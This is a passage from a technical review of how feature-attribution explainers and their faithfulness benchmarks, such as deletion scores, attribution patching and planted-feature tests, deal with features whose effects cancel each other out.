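| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| | KernelSHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| | KernelSHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
| | KernelSHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
| | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one run of each explainer's 2019 version on three small recurrent networks. A random ranking would put an unselected word first about nine times in ten, so all three explainers did far better than chance.

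KernelSHAP's average of 9.25 for palate must be a misprint. If only 9.20% of the reviews contain an error, that average requires a standard deviation of at least 29, but the paper gives 9.70.

L2X did worse than KernelSHAP on most measures, although the test suits methods that, like L2X, search for sufficient subsets. Camburu and colleagues set L2X to pick as many words as human annotators had highlighted on average, which was 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects. The networks selected fewer words, so L2X had to pick too many. Camburu also suggests that the networks may have selected most of the redundant words, which would make the test fairer to LIME and KernelSHAP.

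In one palate review, the network selected only the word "gorgeous". L2X's top five words included "mouthfeel" and "lacing" but not "gorgeous". A human judge who assumed that the network relied on sensible words might well have accepted "mouthfeel" as a good explanation of a palate rating.

### The gap in the proof

The 2019 paper states that the unselected words in the remaining reviews make "zero contribution" to the prediction. Its proof is that removing an unselected word that mattered would change the prediction, but removing all the unselected words together does not, so none of them can have mattered.

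That conclusion doesn't follow, because the unselected words can form a cancelling group, whose effects show up when the words are removed one at a time but cancel when all of them are removed.

A handshake can pass the re-run in this way. Suppose a selector picks "a" if the text contains "a" but not "good", and otherwise picks "the" if present. The predictor returns 0 for "a", 1 for "the" and 0.5 if nothing is selected. Given "The beer has a good taste", the model selects "the" and returns 1. It does the same given only "the", so the review passes the re-run. But deleting "good" makes the selector switch to "a", and the score falls to 0. Deleting "a" as well brings the score back to 1, so "a" and "good" form a cancelling pair.

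The test then marks "the" as relevant, because the predictor returns 0.5 without it. An explainer that removes one word at a time gives "good" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 0.5. This ranking is a fair description of the model, but the test counts it as an error.

The thesis assumes that unselected words are irrelevant, but warns that they may include features that cancel each other out. It no longer claims that these words contribute nothing.

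### Errors that are not the explainer's fault

A genuine cancellation can lower an explainer's result on this test even without a handshake. Suppose a selector-predictor model scores each text exactly as the beer model in the second section does, and always selects a minimal sufficient subset. For the review with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, it could select "amazing" and "appearance". Removing either word from the predictor's input lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the test marks both as relevant.

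Ranked by the size of their published Shapley values, the words are "amazing", "good", "bad", "smell", "appearance" and "taste". Three unselected words rank above "appearance", so the test counts them as misranked. But a reader needs these words to see that the smell and the taste offset each other.

The test can also mark a word when the change in score is an artefact of removing it. Suppose the model that scores only smell selects all of "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". Removing "Tastes" changes the score from −0.3 to −1, so the test marks it. In a longer review, an explainer would then have to rank "Tastes" above every unselected word to avoid an error.

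Camburu worries most about reviews that combine the two problems, where an explainer is penalised for ranking a genuine cancelling group above a word that matters only through an artefact. She expects this to be rare, because the selector would have to leave out the genuine group and include the artefact, but she does not measure how often it happens.

### What the dropped reviews can tell us

The second filter drops every review in which no selected word matters by itself, including any review whose selected words all behave like those in the four-word rule. The test therefore covers only reviews where single-word removal already finds something, and explainers get no credit for finding groups of words that single-word removal misses.

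As the first section explained, plain redundancy and a strict threshold could also be reasons why this filter drops so many reviews.

The shares of reviews that the test drops are also not upper limits on how often features cancel. Removing one word at a time detects a simple cancelling pair such as "good" and "bad", so a review with such a pair stays in the test. The shares also concern only the selected words, while the groups that undermine the "zero contribution" claim are among the unselected words.

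One more run per review, with no words selected, would have narrowed down the reasons. The network then returns a default score, as it did for sentences that had nothing to do with beer. If a dropped review's score differs from this default by at least 0.1, the selected words matter as a group, so their effects do not cancel completely. If the two scores are about the same, either the words have no effect or their effects cancel, and removing parts of the selection could show which. The published statistics don't include this comparison.

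### The proposed repair

Camburu proposes finding cancelling groups among the unselected words by removing each word on its own from the full review. The re-run already showed that removing all of them together leaves the prediction unchanged, so if removing one word changes it, that word belongs to a cancelling group. In the beer review, removing "good" lowers the score from 1 to 0.4. The tester can then drop the review or move words to the relevant set.

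The repair needs only 121 to 137 extra runs for an average review, while LIME and KernelSHAP each used 10,000 altered versions of every review. Camburu left the repair for future work.

The repair also drops reviews that the test handles well. Suppose the smell model selects only "peculiar" and "smell" from "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". The Shapley values give "Tastes" twice as much weight as "peculiar", and the test rightly counts this as an error. But removing "Tastes" changes the score to −1, so the repair flags a cancelling group and drops the review. Moving "Tastes" to the relevant set would be worse, because the test would then count the artefact as correct.

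The repair fails on the four-word rule, as the first section showed, and so do two related checks in the thesis. Both checks run the model on only the unselected words. If the output differs from the baseline, these words include a redundant feature, and if it equals the original prediction, they include another sufficient subset. The four words together return the baseline score of 0, so neither check flags them unless the original prediction is also 0.

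Removing every pair of words would expose this rule but not larger versions of it (see the fourth section). For 121 unselected words, that takes 7,260 more runs, still fewer than LIME used.

Even if repaired, the test would have a limited scope. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that SelPredVerif does not check the relative importance of features and works only with selector-predictor models. It therefore can't be used to grade explanations of a model already in use unless that model is a selector-predictor model.

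### Benchmarks with planted features

Another approach is to plant features whose importance the designers control. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained networks to rely on them to different degrees. The benchmark checks whether explainers give too much importance to features that matter less. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network trained on artificial data need not use the features that the designers planted.

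Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this difficulty by setting the weights of small networks by hand. One of their tests, Conflicting Features, has ten numerical features and ten yes-or-no features that can cancel them. They compare this test to a medical model in which a normal temperature lowers the predicted risk of death, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

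The table gives the mean squared error of each method on this test, for the hand-built networks and for networks trained on the same data.

| Method | Hand-built | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME, ordinary regression | 0.179 | 0.253 |
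| LIME, lasso regression | 0.092 | 0.113 |

Lee and colleagues explain that the gradient methods assign a score of zero to both features of a cancelled pair in the hand-built network. They suggest that trained networks spread a conflict over many units, so less of it disappears. The trained networks also had a prediction error of 0.160, so the planted answers describe them only roughly.

They blame KernelSHAP's poor result on its use of a linear model to approximate a non-linear one. This can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values even for a non-linear model when it uses all subsets of features. Sampling too few subsets is a more likely cause.

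### The answer depends on the order of removal

Lee and colleagues compute the correct scores for Conflicting Features by removing the cancelling feature before the numerical one. In another test, Feature Interaction, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one, and they remove the numerical feature first. Complete cancellation is the case where the new weight is 0, so the two tests give different correct scores for the same function.

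Take a numerical feature that would add 4 to the output and a second feature that cancels it:

| Order of removal | Numerical feature | Cancelling feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling feature first | +4 | −4 |
| Numerical feature first | 0 | 0 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley) | +2 | −2 |

If the first row is correct, an attribution of two zeros has four times the squared error of the Shapley values, the same pattern as in the tests of CAFE. In the benchmark, the gradient methods' error is about three times that of the sampled Shapley values, so the choice of order probably explains most of the difference. With the other order, the gradient methods would have no error on these pairs.

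The benchmark's language-model test also shows how much the task matters. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". On the more reliable version of this model, removing one word at a time got a perfect score of 1.000, while sampled Shapley values got 0.669 and integrated gradients got 0.040. Removing single words works well when one word decides the output and nothing else duplicates or offsets its effect.

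### Comparing the scores of whole groups

A benchmark can avoid choosing an order by comparing totals for groups of features. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) uses models that add up several known functions. If one function depends on two features, the paper's MatchEffects algorithm compares the function's value with the sum of the explainer's scores for those features.

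This works for the four-word rule, which adds one function for the praise and one for the complaints. The praise contributes +1 in total. The Shapley values of the two praise words, ½ each, add up to that total, but the zeros from removing one word at a time do not.

But the sum can hide a cancellation inside a function. XNOR, for example, is a single function whose value at (1, 1) is 1. SHAP's scores measure the difference from a baseline, so the comparison adds the baseline value of 1 to the two Shapley values of 0. The total matches the function's value exactly, although neither score shows that the output depends on the features. Carmichael and Scheirer also measure how closely the groups of features match. This measure is 0.5 when a function uses two features and the explainer scores them separately, which is a sign that the comparison is coarse.

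*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) continued this work with 2,000 artificial models and several real datasets. SHAP did best, but the errors of all five explainers grew with the number of features and interactions. Because the comparison uses totals, these errors do not show how often an explainer missed features that offset each other within a function.

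The definition of conflicting feature sets from Dejl and colleagues, given in the third section, covers such groups directly. Removing the first set changes the model's output in one direction, and then removing the second changes it in the opposite direction. The size of the conflict is the smaller of these two changes. An explainer hides the conflict if it gives the opposed set a total score of zero, or if the two sets' totals do not have opposite signs. It underreports the conflict if the opposed set's total is smaller than the size of the conflict.

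For the four-word rule, removing both complaints raises the output by 1, and then removing both words of praise lowers it by 1, so the size of the conflict is 1. Removing one word at a time misses this conflict, while Shapley values capture it in full. But a tester who applies the definition to every conflict has to search through pairs of feature sets, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of features.

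The definition also counts artefacts as conflicts. In the smell review, removing "Tastes" changes the score from −0.3 to −1, and then removing "horrible" changes it back, which counts as a conflict of size 0.7. An explainer that gave both words zero would hide this conflict, although zeros describe how the model processed the original review.

*XAI-Units* does not test this distinction, because its cancellations are genuine by design and setting a feature to 0 does not change what the other features mean. Its cancelling features also come in pairs, without the redundancy that makes the four-word rule hard to detect. Users can build networks for any logical formula, including the one that compares OR(a, b) with OR(c, d), but the benchmark has no correct scores for such formulas because its designers found a baseline difficult to define.

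None of these benchmarks tests whether an explainer reports a genuine cancellation and ignores one caused by an artefact. The rule-based beer and smell models in the 2020 paper by Camburu and colleagues provide a known example of each.

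## What deletion and sufficiency scores do with cancelling groups

For most trained models, nobody has a list of the features they use. Researchers still need to compare explainers on these models, because explainers often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Without a list of correct features, researchers usually grade an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. A cancelling group can distort this grade, because removing the whole group doesn't change the output.

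### How the scores work

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early deletion test called pixel-flipping. The tester records the model's output, removes the feature with the highest score, and repeats these steps until no features are left. A steep fall in the output counts in the explanation's favour.

Several scores have grown out of this idea. Let T be the set of features that an explanation names, or its k highest-ranked features.

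- Deletion adds up the outputs as the tester removes features from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Lower is better.
- Insertion starts from the baseline and adds up the outputs as features return in the same order. Higher is better.
- Comprehensiveness is v(N) − v(N∖T), the drop in output when T is missing. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is v(N) − v(T), the drop when only T is present. Lower is better.
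- Sensitivity-n removes many random sets of n features and correlates the changes in output with the sums of the removed features' scores. Higher is better.
- Infidelity, which Dejl and colleagues used to test CAFE, is the average squared difference between those sums and the actual changes. Lower is better.

Testers often compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for several values of k. Hase and colleagues average over a few explanation sizes, while *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a version that covers every step from the full text to an empty one.

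### Scores for the four-word text

The four-word rule returns 0 for the full text and 0 for the empty text. An explanation that names all four words therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 0 − 0 = 0. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is normally a perfect result. An explanation that names no words gets the same two scores, even though the first explanation correctly lists the words the model uses.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of such measures, classifies comprehensiveness as a check for false positives, which are features that an explanation names even though they don't matter. All four words would fail this check. Adding words to the text that the model ignores does not help, because an explanation that names four of them also gets 0 on both scores.

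Deletion curves look at the steps in between, but the result depends on the order of removal. The words' Shapley values are +½ for praise and −½ for complaints, so if the tester ranks words by the size of their scores, all four tie. The 24 possible orders produce four different curves:

| Order of removal | Output, from full to empty text | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| amazing, awesome, horrible, awful | 0, 0, −1, −1, 0 | −2 |
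| amazing, horrible, awesome, awful | 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 | −1 |
| amazing, horrible, awful, awesome | 0, 0, 0, +1, 0 | +1 |
| horrible, awful, amazing, awesome | 0, 0, +1, +1, 0 | +2 |

So the same explanation can get the best or worst possible deletion score, depending on how the software breaks ties. If it breaks them randomly, the average score is 0. The deletion order is also random for an explanation that gives every word a score of 0, so it gets the same average.

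Ranking by signed score removes the problem here, because praise then always comes first, and the Shapley values get −2. But a fixed order still tests each word in only one context. As *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) points out, insertion measures a feature's effect only when higher-ranked features are present, and deletion only when lower-ranked ones are.

### Opposite effects among the top-ranked features

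Cancellation can also make comprehensiveness scores favour a poor explanation over a good one. In an additive model whose four features contribute +5, −5, +1 and +1, removing the two contributions largest in magnitude leaves the output unchanged, while removing the two smallest lowers it by 2. With k = 2, an explanation that ranks the smallest contributions first therefore scores better than one that ranks the largest first.

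In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) found this bias in tests of explainers for time series. They propose the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which is computed by removing features one at a time and adding up the absolute changes between consecutive steps. In the example above, removing the two features with the largest contributions gives 5 + 5 = 10, and removing the two with the smallest gives 1 + 1 = 2. A companion score, computed by removing the lowest-ranked features first, should stay small.

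The table gives their results for a network that predicts deaths from hospital records. The middle column shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after they masked the top-ranked 10% of data points at once, so lower is better. For CPD, higher is better.

| Method | Predictions unchanged | CPD, top 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
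| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING (their own method) | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Integrated gradients comes first or third in the middle column, depending only on whether points are ranked using the sign of their attributions. Jang and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons favoured methods whose top-ranked points all move the output in the same direction.

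For the four-word text, CPD is 2 whatever order the words are removed in. If the text also contains four words that the model ignores, an explanation that ranks the opinion words first has a CPD of 2 after four removals, and one that ranks the ignored words first has a CPD of 0. CPD therefore detects the group that comprehensiveness misses.

Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between removing positive and negative features can inflate CPD. Suppose a model adds +1, +1, −1 and −1 and clips the total to the range from −1 to 1. Removing both positive features first gives a CPD of 2, because clipping hides two of the changes, while alternating gives 4.

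CPD also gives high scores to artefacts. In the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", masking "Tastes" and then "horrible" moves the smell score from −0.3 to −1 and back, for a CPD of 1.4. Masking "peculiar" and "smell", the two words that produced the original score, gives a CPD of only 0.3. Comprehensiveness works better here, because masking "Tastes" and "horrible" together leaves the score unchanged.

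### Removing random subsets

Sensitivity-n and infidelity remove features without following the explanation's ranking, so they sometimes remove both words of praise and leave a complaint, which exposes the dependence. The table compares the Shapley values with an explanation that gives every word 0. Its infidelity scores are averages over all sixteen subsets.

| Score | Shapley values | All zeros |
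|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the words with non-zero scores | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency of the words with non-zero scores | 0 | 0 |
| Average deletion score, ranked by size | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity-n, n = 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Sensitivity-n, n = 2 or 3 | 1 | undefined |
| Infidelity | 0.125 | 0.375 |

With n = 1, no removal changes the output, so there is nothing to correlate. With n = 2, the sums of the Shapley values match the actual changes exactly. The remaining error comes from the redundancy within each side, so no other set of single-word scores has an infidelity below 0.125.

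The number of removed features matters in longer texts. If the four words are in a text of 100 words, removing ten words at random changes the output in only about 1.8% of draws, while removing fifty changes it in about 38%. A tester who removes only a few features to keep the text realistic will rarely expose such a group.

Random removal can still produce unreasonable grades. For XNOR at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), single removal correctly gives each feature a score of 1. Averaged over the four subsets, infidelity is 1 for these scores and 0.5 for a blank explanation that gives both features 0. The blank explanation gets the better (lower) result because the scores of 1 add up to a predicted change of 2 when both features are missing, while the actual change is 0.

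An alternative to random subsets is to test positive and negative features separately, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does. One test removes the features that raised the output most, which should lower it, and the other removes those that lowered it most, which should raise it. With the Shapley values of the four words, the first test changes the output by −1 and the second by +1. Both tests need correct signs, so an explainer that reports only the size of each effect would get no credit.

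### Features generated to be null or redundant

A tester can also generate an input whose effect on the network is known in advance. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) take a network trained on photographs and, without changing it, adjust the pixels in two small patches of a random-noise image until the network responds in a chosen way.

In the null-feature test, the first patch activates class A. The second activates class B, and the procedure penalizes any effect it has on the output for class A, whether or not the first patch is present. An explanation of the output for class A should therefore ignore the second patch. In the saturation test, either patch alone produces the same output for class A as both together, as with "amazing" and "awesome". Khakzar and colleagues expect an explainer to credit both patches equally, and they measure the correlation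 between the two patches' scores across inputs.

They applied nine methods, using 1,000 generated inputs for the null-feature test:

| Method | Null feature (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | −0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
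| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.221 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the null-feature figure as the null patch's share of all attribution, but values of 1.00 and 1.03 make more sense as the null patch's score divided by the other patch's.

Extremal Perturbation does best on the null-patch test and worst on the saturation test. It searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it leaves out null patches and keeps only one of two redundant patches. That result is correct if the goal is to find a minimal sufficient subset. Guided backpropagation does best on the saturation test, but it also credits null patches, so it probably credits everything in the image. Khakzar and colleagues make the same point and advise reading the two tests together.

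In another test with one patch for each of two classes, Grad-CAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation mostly moved their scores to the correct patch when the class changed. FullGrad gave almost the same explanation for both classes.

None of these tests uses planted features that offset each other. Reproducing the four-word rule would take four patches, and the procedure would have to control the output for sixteen combinations instead of four. Khakzar and colleagues say adding features makes the optimization harder.

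Cancellation may also affect the null-feature test. The procedure makes the second patch null as a whole, but some pixels inside it could still raise the output for class A while others lower it by the same amount. The patch would then be a cancelling group, and a method that credited its pixels would be partly right.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

All these scores need a way to remove features, and the choice can change which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) graded more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 network with over 2,000 photographs. They repeated the deletion test but replaced the deleted pixels with different baselines, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed considerably with the baseline, and it was similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

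Insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, but this was because, on average, 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. An insertion test starts with nothing but the baseline, so it favours whichever method most quickly restores input the network can recognize. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images much closer to normal ones.

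Picard and colleagues compared 12 methods using 10 baselines and found that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score still gave rankings that depended on the baseline. Other researchers had proposed this combination, called symmetric relevance gain, as a more consistent measure.

Even a linear model has this problem. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ with the input (1, 1), where the output is 4. With a baseline of 0, deleting x₁ first gives outputs of 1 and then 0, while deleting x₂ first gives 3 and then 0, so starting with x₁ scores better. If removal instead means adding random noise between 0 and 1, each removal raises a feature by ½ on average. Deleting x₁ first then gives average outputs of 5.5 and 6, while deleting x₂ first gives 4.5 and 6, so starting with x₂ scores better.

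Picard and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but their proof for noise has the order reversed. They conclude that the feature with the largest weight should go first, but that is the worst choice when the noise has a positive average. The best order still depends on the baseline, so their main point holds.

The score also changes if the features cancel under only one baseline. In the first section's example, f = x₁ + x₂ with the input (3, 1), an explanation that names both features gets a comprehensiveness score of 0 with a baseline of (2, 2) and 4 with a baseline of (0, 0).

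Picard and colleagues suggest generating a separate baseline image for each network, one that sends only zeros to its last layer. These baselines removed information well and stayed closer to the training data than the usual ones did, but this doesn't show that the resulting ranking of explainers is correct. The researchers reject image generators as an alternative because a generator can restore the information that was removed. For example, if a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a generator will fill in the missing snow with more snow.

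### High scores for poor explanations

An explanation can get an excellent score without describing the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built an explainer that directly optimizes the insertion score. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of 11 existing methods. But its maps were fragmented, and its deletion score was worse than those of all 11 methods.

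Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the complete image. The optimized explanation kept 82% of its insertion score, compared with 38% to 46% for the existing methods. The selected pixels were apparently producing the right class through other channels. When they started the same optimization from a black image, it made several convolutional networks predict a requested class in 92.8% to 100% of cases.

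Retraining the model after removing features deals with the unfamiliar inputs but brings back the problem of signs. The ROAR (remove and retrain) test deletes the top-ranked features from all the training data and retrains the model, and a large loss of accuracy counts as a success for the ranking. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) applied ROAR to three gradient methods on three image datasets, and all three methods did worse than random rankings.

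They blame features with negative scores, which remain in the images when the tester removes the highest-scoring features first. Such a feature may be evidence for the correct class but stronger evidence for another class. The retrained network can then use it to recognize the correct class.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Under this test, integrated gradients beat the other two methods on all three datasets. On larger networks, Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy gap between keeping the top-ranked features and removing them. For integrated gradients, it was 21.50 on ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on Swin, a vision transformer.

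They suggest that the drop may occur because long flat stretches on the path from the baseline dominate the average gradient, or because opposite effects cancel along the path. Their example of cancellation is (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives both features 0, as it does for XNOR. Adding noise to the path raised the gap on Swin to 30.05, which would fit either explanation.

Full retraining also makes cancelling groups disappear, for the reason given in the first section, so ROAR cannot test whether an explainer finds them.

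Some tests for language models remove each word only partly, in proportion to its attribution score, so a method that gives high scores throughout the text removes more of it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the amount of information each method is expected to remove. This makes comparisons fairer, but it does not fix a test in which removing the correct words leaves the output unchanged.

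### A procedure for grading explainers

The following steps would keep cancelling groups from distorting a comparison, or at least make the distortion visible.

1. State what counts as relevant. Camburu and colleagues ask researchers to specify which kind of explanation a method is meant to find. For the four-word text, the empty explanation is right if the aim is a minimal sufficient subset and wrong if the aim is to list every word that the model uses. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions, including how the model handles missing features.

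2. Plant cancelling groups among features that the model ignores. The four-word rule in a longer text is one suitable case, XNOR is another, and a version with three words on each side would test explainers that examine only pairs. Grade a blank explanation as well. If it does as well as the correct one, the score cannot detect the group.

3. Remove random subsets as well as the top-ranked features. Use several sizes, including about half of the input, and record the change at each step so that opposite changes remain visible. When features tie, report the range of results over different orders.

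4. Use several removal methods and publish the ranking for each. Averaging the rankings would hide cases in which one explainer wins only with black patches or only with noise. For a group that appears to cancel, natural substitutions can help to show whether the removal caused the effect.

5. Report predictions without any single-feature effect separately. These are the cases in which single removal fails, and dropping them, as Camburu and colleagues did in SelPredVerif, can discard much of the data. The extra run on the baseline described in the previous section helps to sort them.

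## The same problem inside the network

Researchers also test the internal parts of a network by removing them one at a time. In a language model, these parts are usually neurons or attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. To ablate a part, researchers replace its activation (the value it produces on a given input), often with zero or an average. The input text stays complete, so no word loses its context, but effects can still cancel, and every later layer may respond to the change.

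### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same model. Suppose a model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". A researcher runs it again with "Beijing" as the city, copies one neuron's activation from that run into the Barcelona run, and checks how much less likely "Spain" becomes. If a is the neuron's original activation, a′ is its activation in the other run, and M is the score of the answer once the later layers have responded, the neuron's effect is

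M(a′) − M(a)

Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching avoids these runs by using the gradient:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Researchers can then apply activation patching to the components with the largest estimates. This check exposes estimates that are too high, but it misses components whose estimates are wrongly low, because those components are never patched.

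### How cancellation hides a component

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which the final layer converts into a prediction. A component therefore affects the prediction directly, through what it adds to the total, and indirectly, because later layers take the total as input.

Suppose a component with activation a adds 2a to the answer's score directly, and a later layer subtracts a². The activation is 1 in the original run and 0 in the other run. Replacing the 1 with 0 removes the direct contribution of 2 and the later layer's subtraction of 1, so the true effect is −1. Attribution patching uses the gradient of 2a − a², which is 2 − 2a, or 0 at a = 1. It gets the direct effect right, at −2, but estimates the indirect effect as +2 instead of +1, so its estimate of the total effect is 0.

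Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The other is that attention weights can be close to their limits, where the gradient is close to zero. To check for cancellation, they compared direct and total effects in the language model Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona prompt. For the three most seriously underestimated neurons that their method recovered, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

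When the ratio of direct to total effect is high, a small error in the indirect effect can greatly change the estimated total. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect is −11.2 times the total. Overestimating its size by 9% would reduce the estimated total to zero. At a ratio of 5.35, this would take an error of 23%. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths. Three neurons on one pair of prompts can't show how common the problem is.

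The proposed remedy, GradDrop, repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time. With L layers, a component's score is

1/(L − 1) × the sum of the absolute values of the L estimates

In the example above, blocking the layer that subtracts a² leaves an estimate of −2. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and so does blocking any unrelated layer, because the cancellation remains. In a network with 36 layers, the score is 2/35, or about 0.06. This is far below the true size of 1, but it can rank the component high enough to be tested exactly.

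GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer. The method AtP\* combines it with a correction for attention weights. Kramár and colleagues found GradDrop less useful over many prompts, because whether effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons in that setting.

Exact patching can also miss a component when its effects are averaged over prompts. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, so a component that raises the score on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the others has zero importance. Their gradient estimates avoid this by taking the absolute value on each prompt before averaging.

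### Two corrections from 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends in response to a patch. They add a term for this curvature. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the estimate becomes

gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the example, the second derivative is −2, so the new term is ½ × (−2) × (−1)² = −1, which equals the missing effect. The calculation takes one more backward pass and doesn't require building the full matrix. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several small steps and apply the correction at each.

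They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
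| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

On Pythia-410M, using a single step made the error more than twice as large because the patch was too large for a local approximation. On the factual task, most of the error remained even with five steps.

A large curvature term relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. Cancellation makes the original estimate small, so this ratio tends to be high for components whose effects are hidden. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36%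 of those flagged had such an error. Zhang and Wang did not compare their correction with AtP\* or separate errors caused by cancellation from other errors.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use activation patching on a few components to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, many estimates are wrong in the same direction, so their method, Guided-AP, measures a representative sample exactly and shifts every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. It uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

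This is unlikely to reveal a particular component hidden by cancellation. Its estimate is small, so the method measures it only if it happens to be in the sample. Otherwise, its estimate is shifted by the same amount as all the others.

Over many prompts, Guided-AP can learn each component's usual error instead. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% without exact measurements on the new prompts. It could correct the estimate for a component whose effects cancel on most prompts, but not for one whose effects cancel only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues also note that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee an accurate estimate of what happens when several change together.

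### When exact ablation finds little

Better approximations can't help if the exact effect is close to zero. If the later layer in the example subtracted 2a instead of a², patching the component would change nothing, although its direct effect would still be −2. In real networks, later components often make up for part of what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. They also found that late layers of neurons lower the score of the most likely next word. A component that raises this word's score can therefore cause later layers to lower it, and removing the component also removes that lowering effect.

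The names task in GPT-2 small is the best-known case. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the model's raw score for the correct name exceeded its score for the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, the ablation would therefore have lowered the margin about three times as much.

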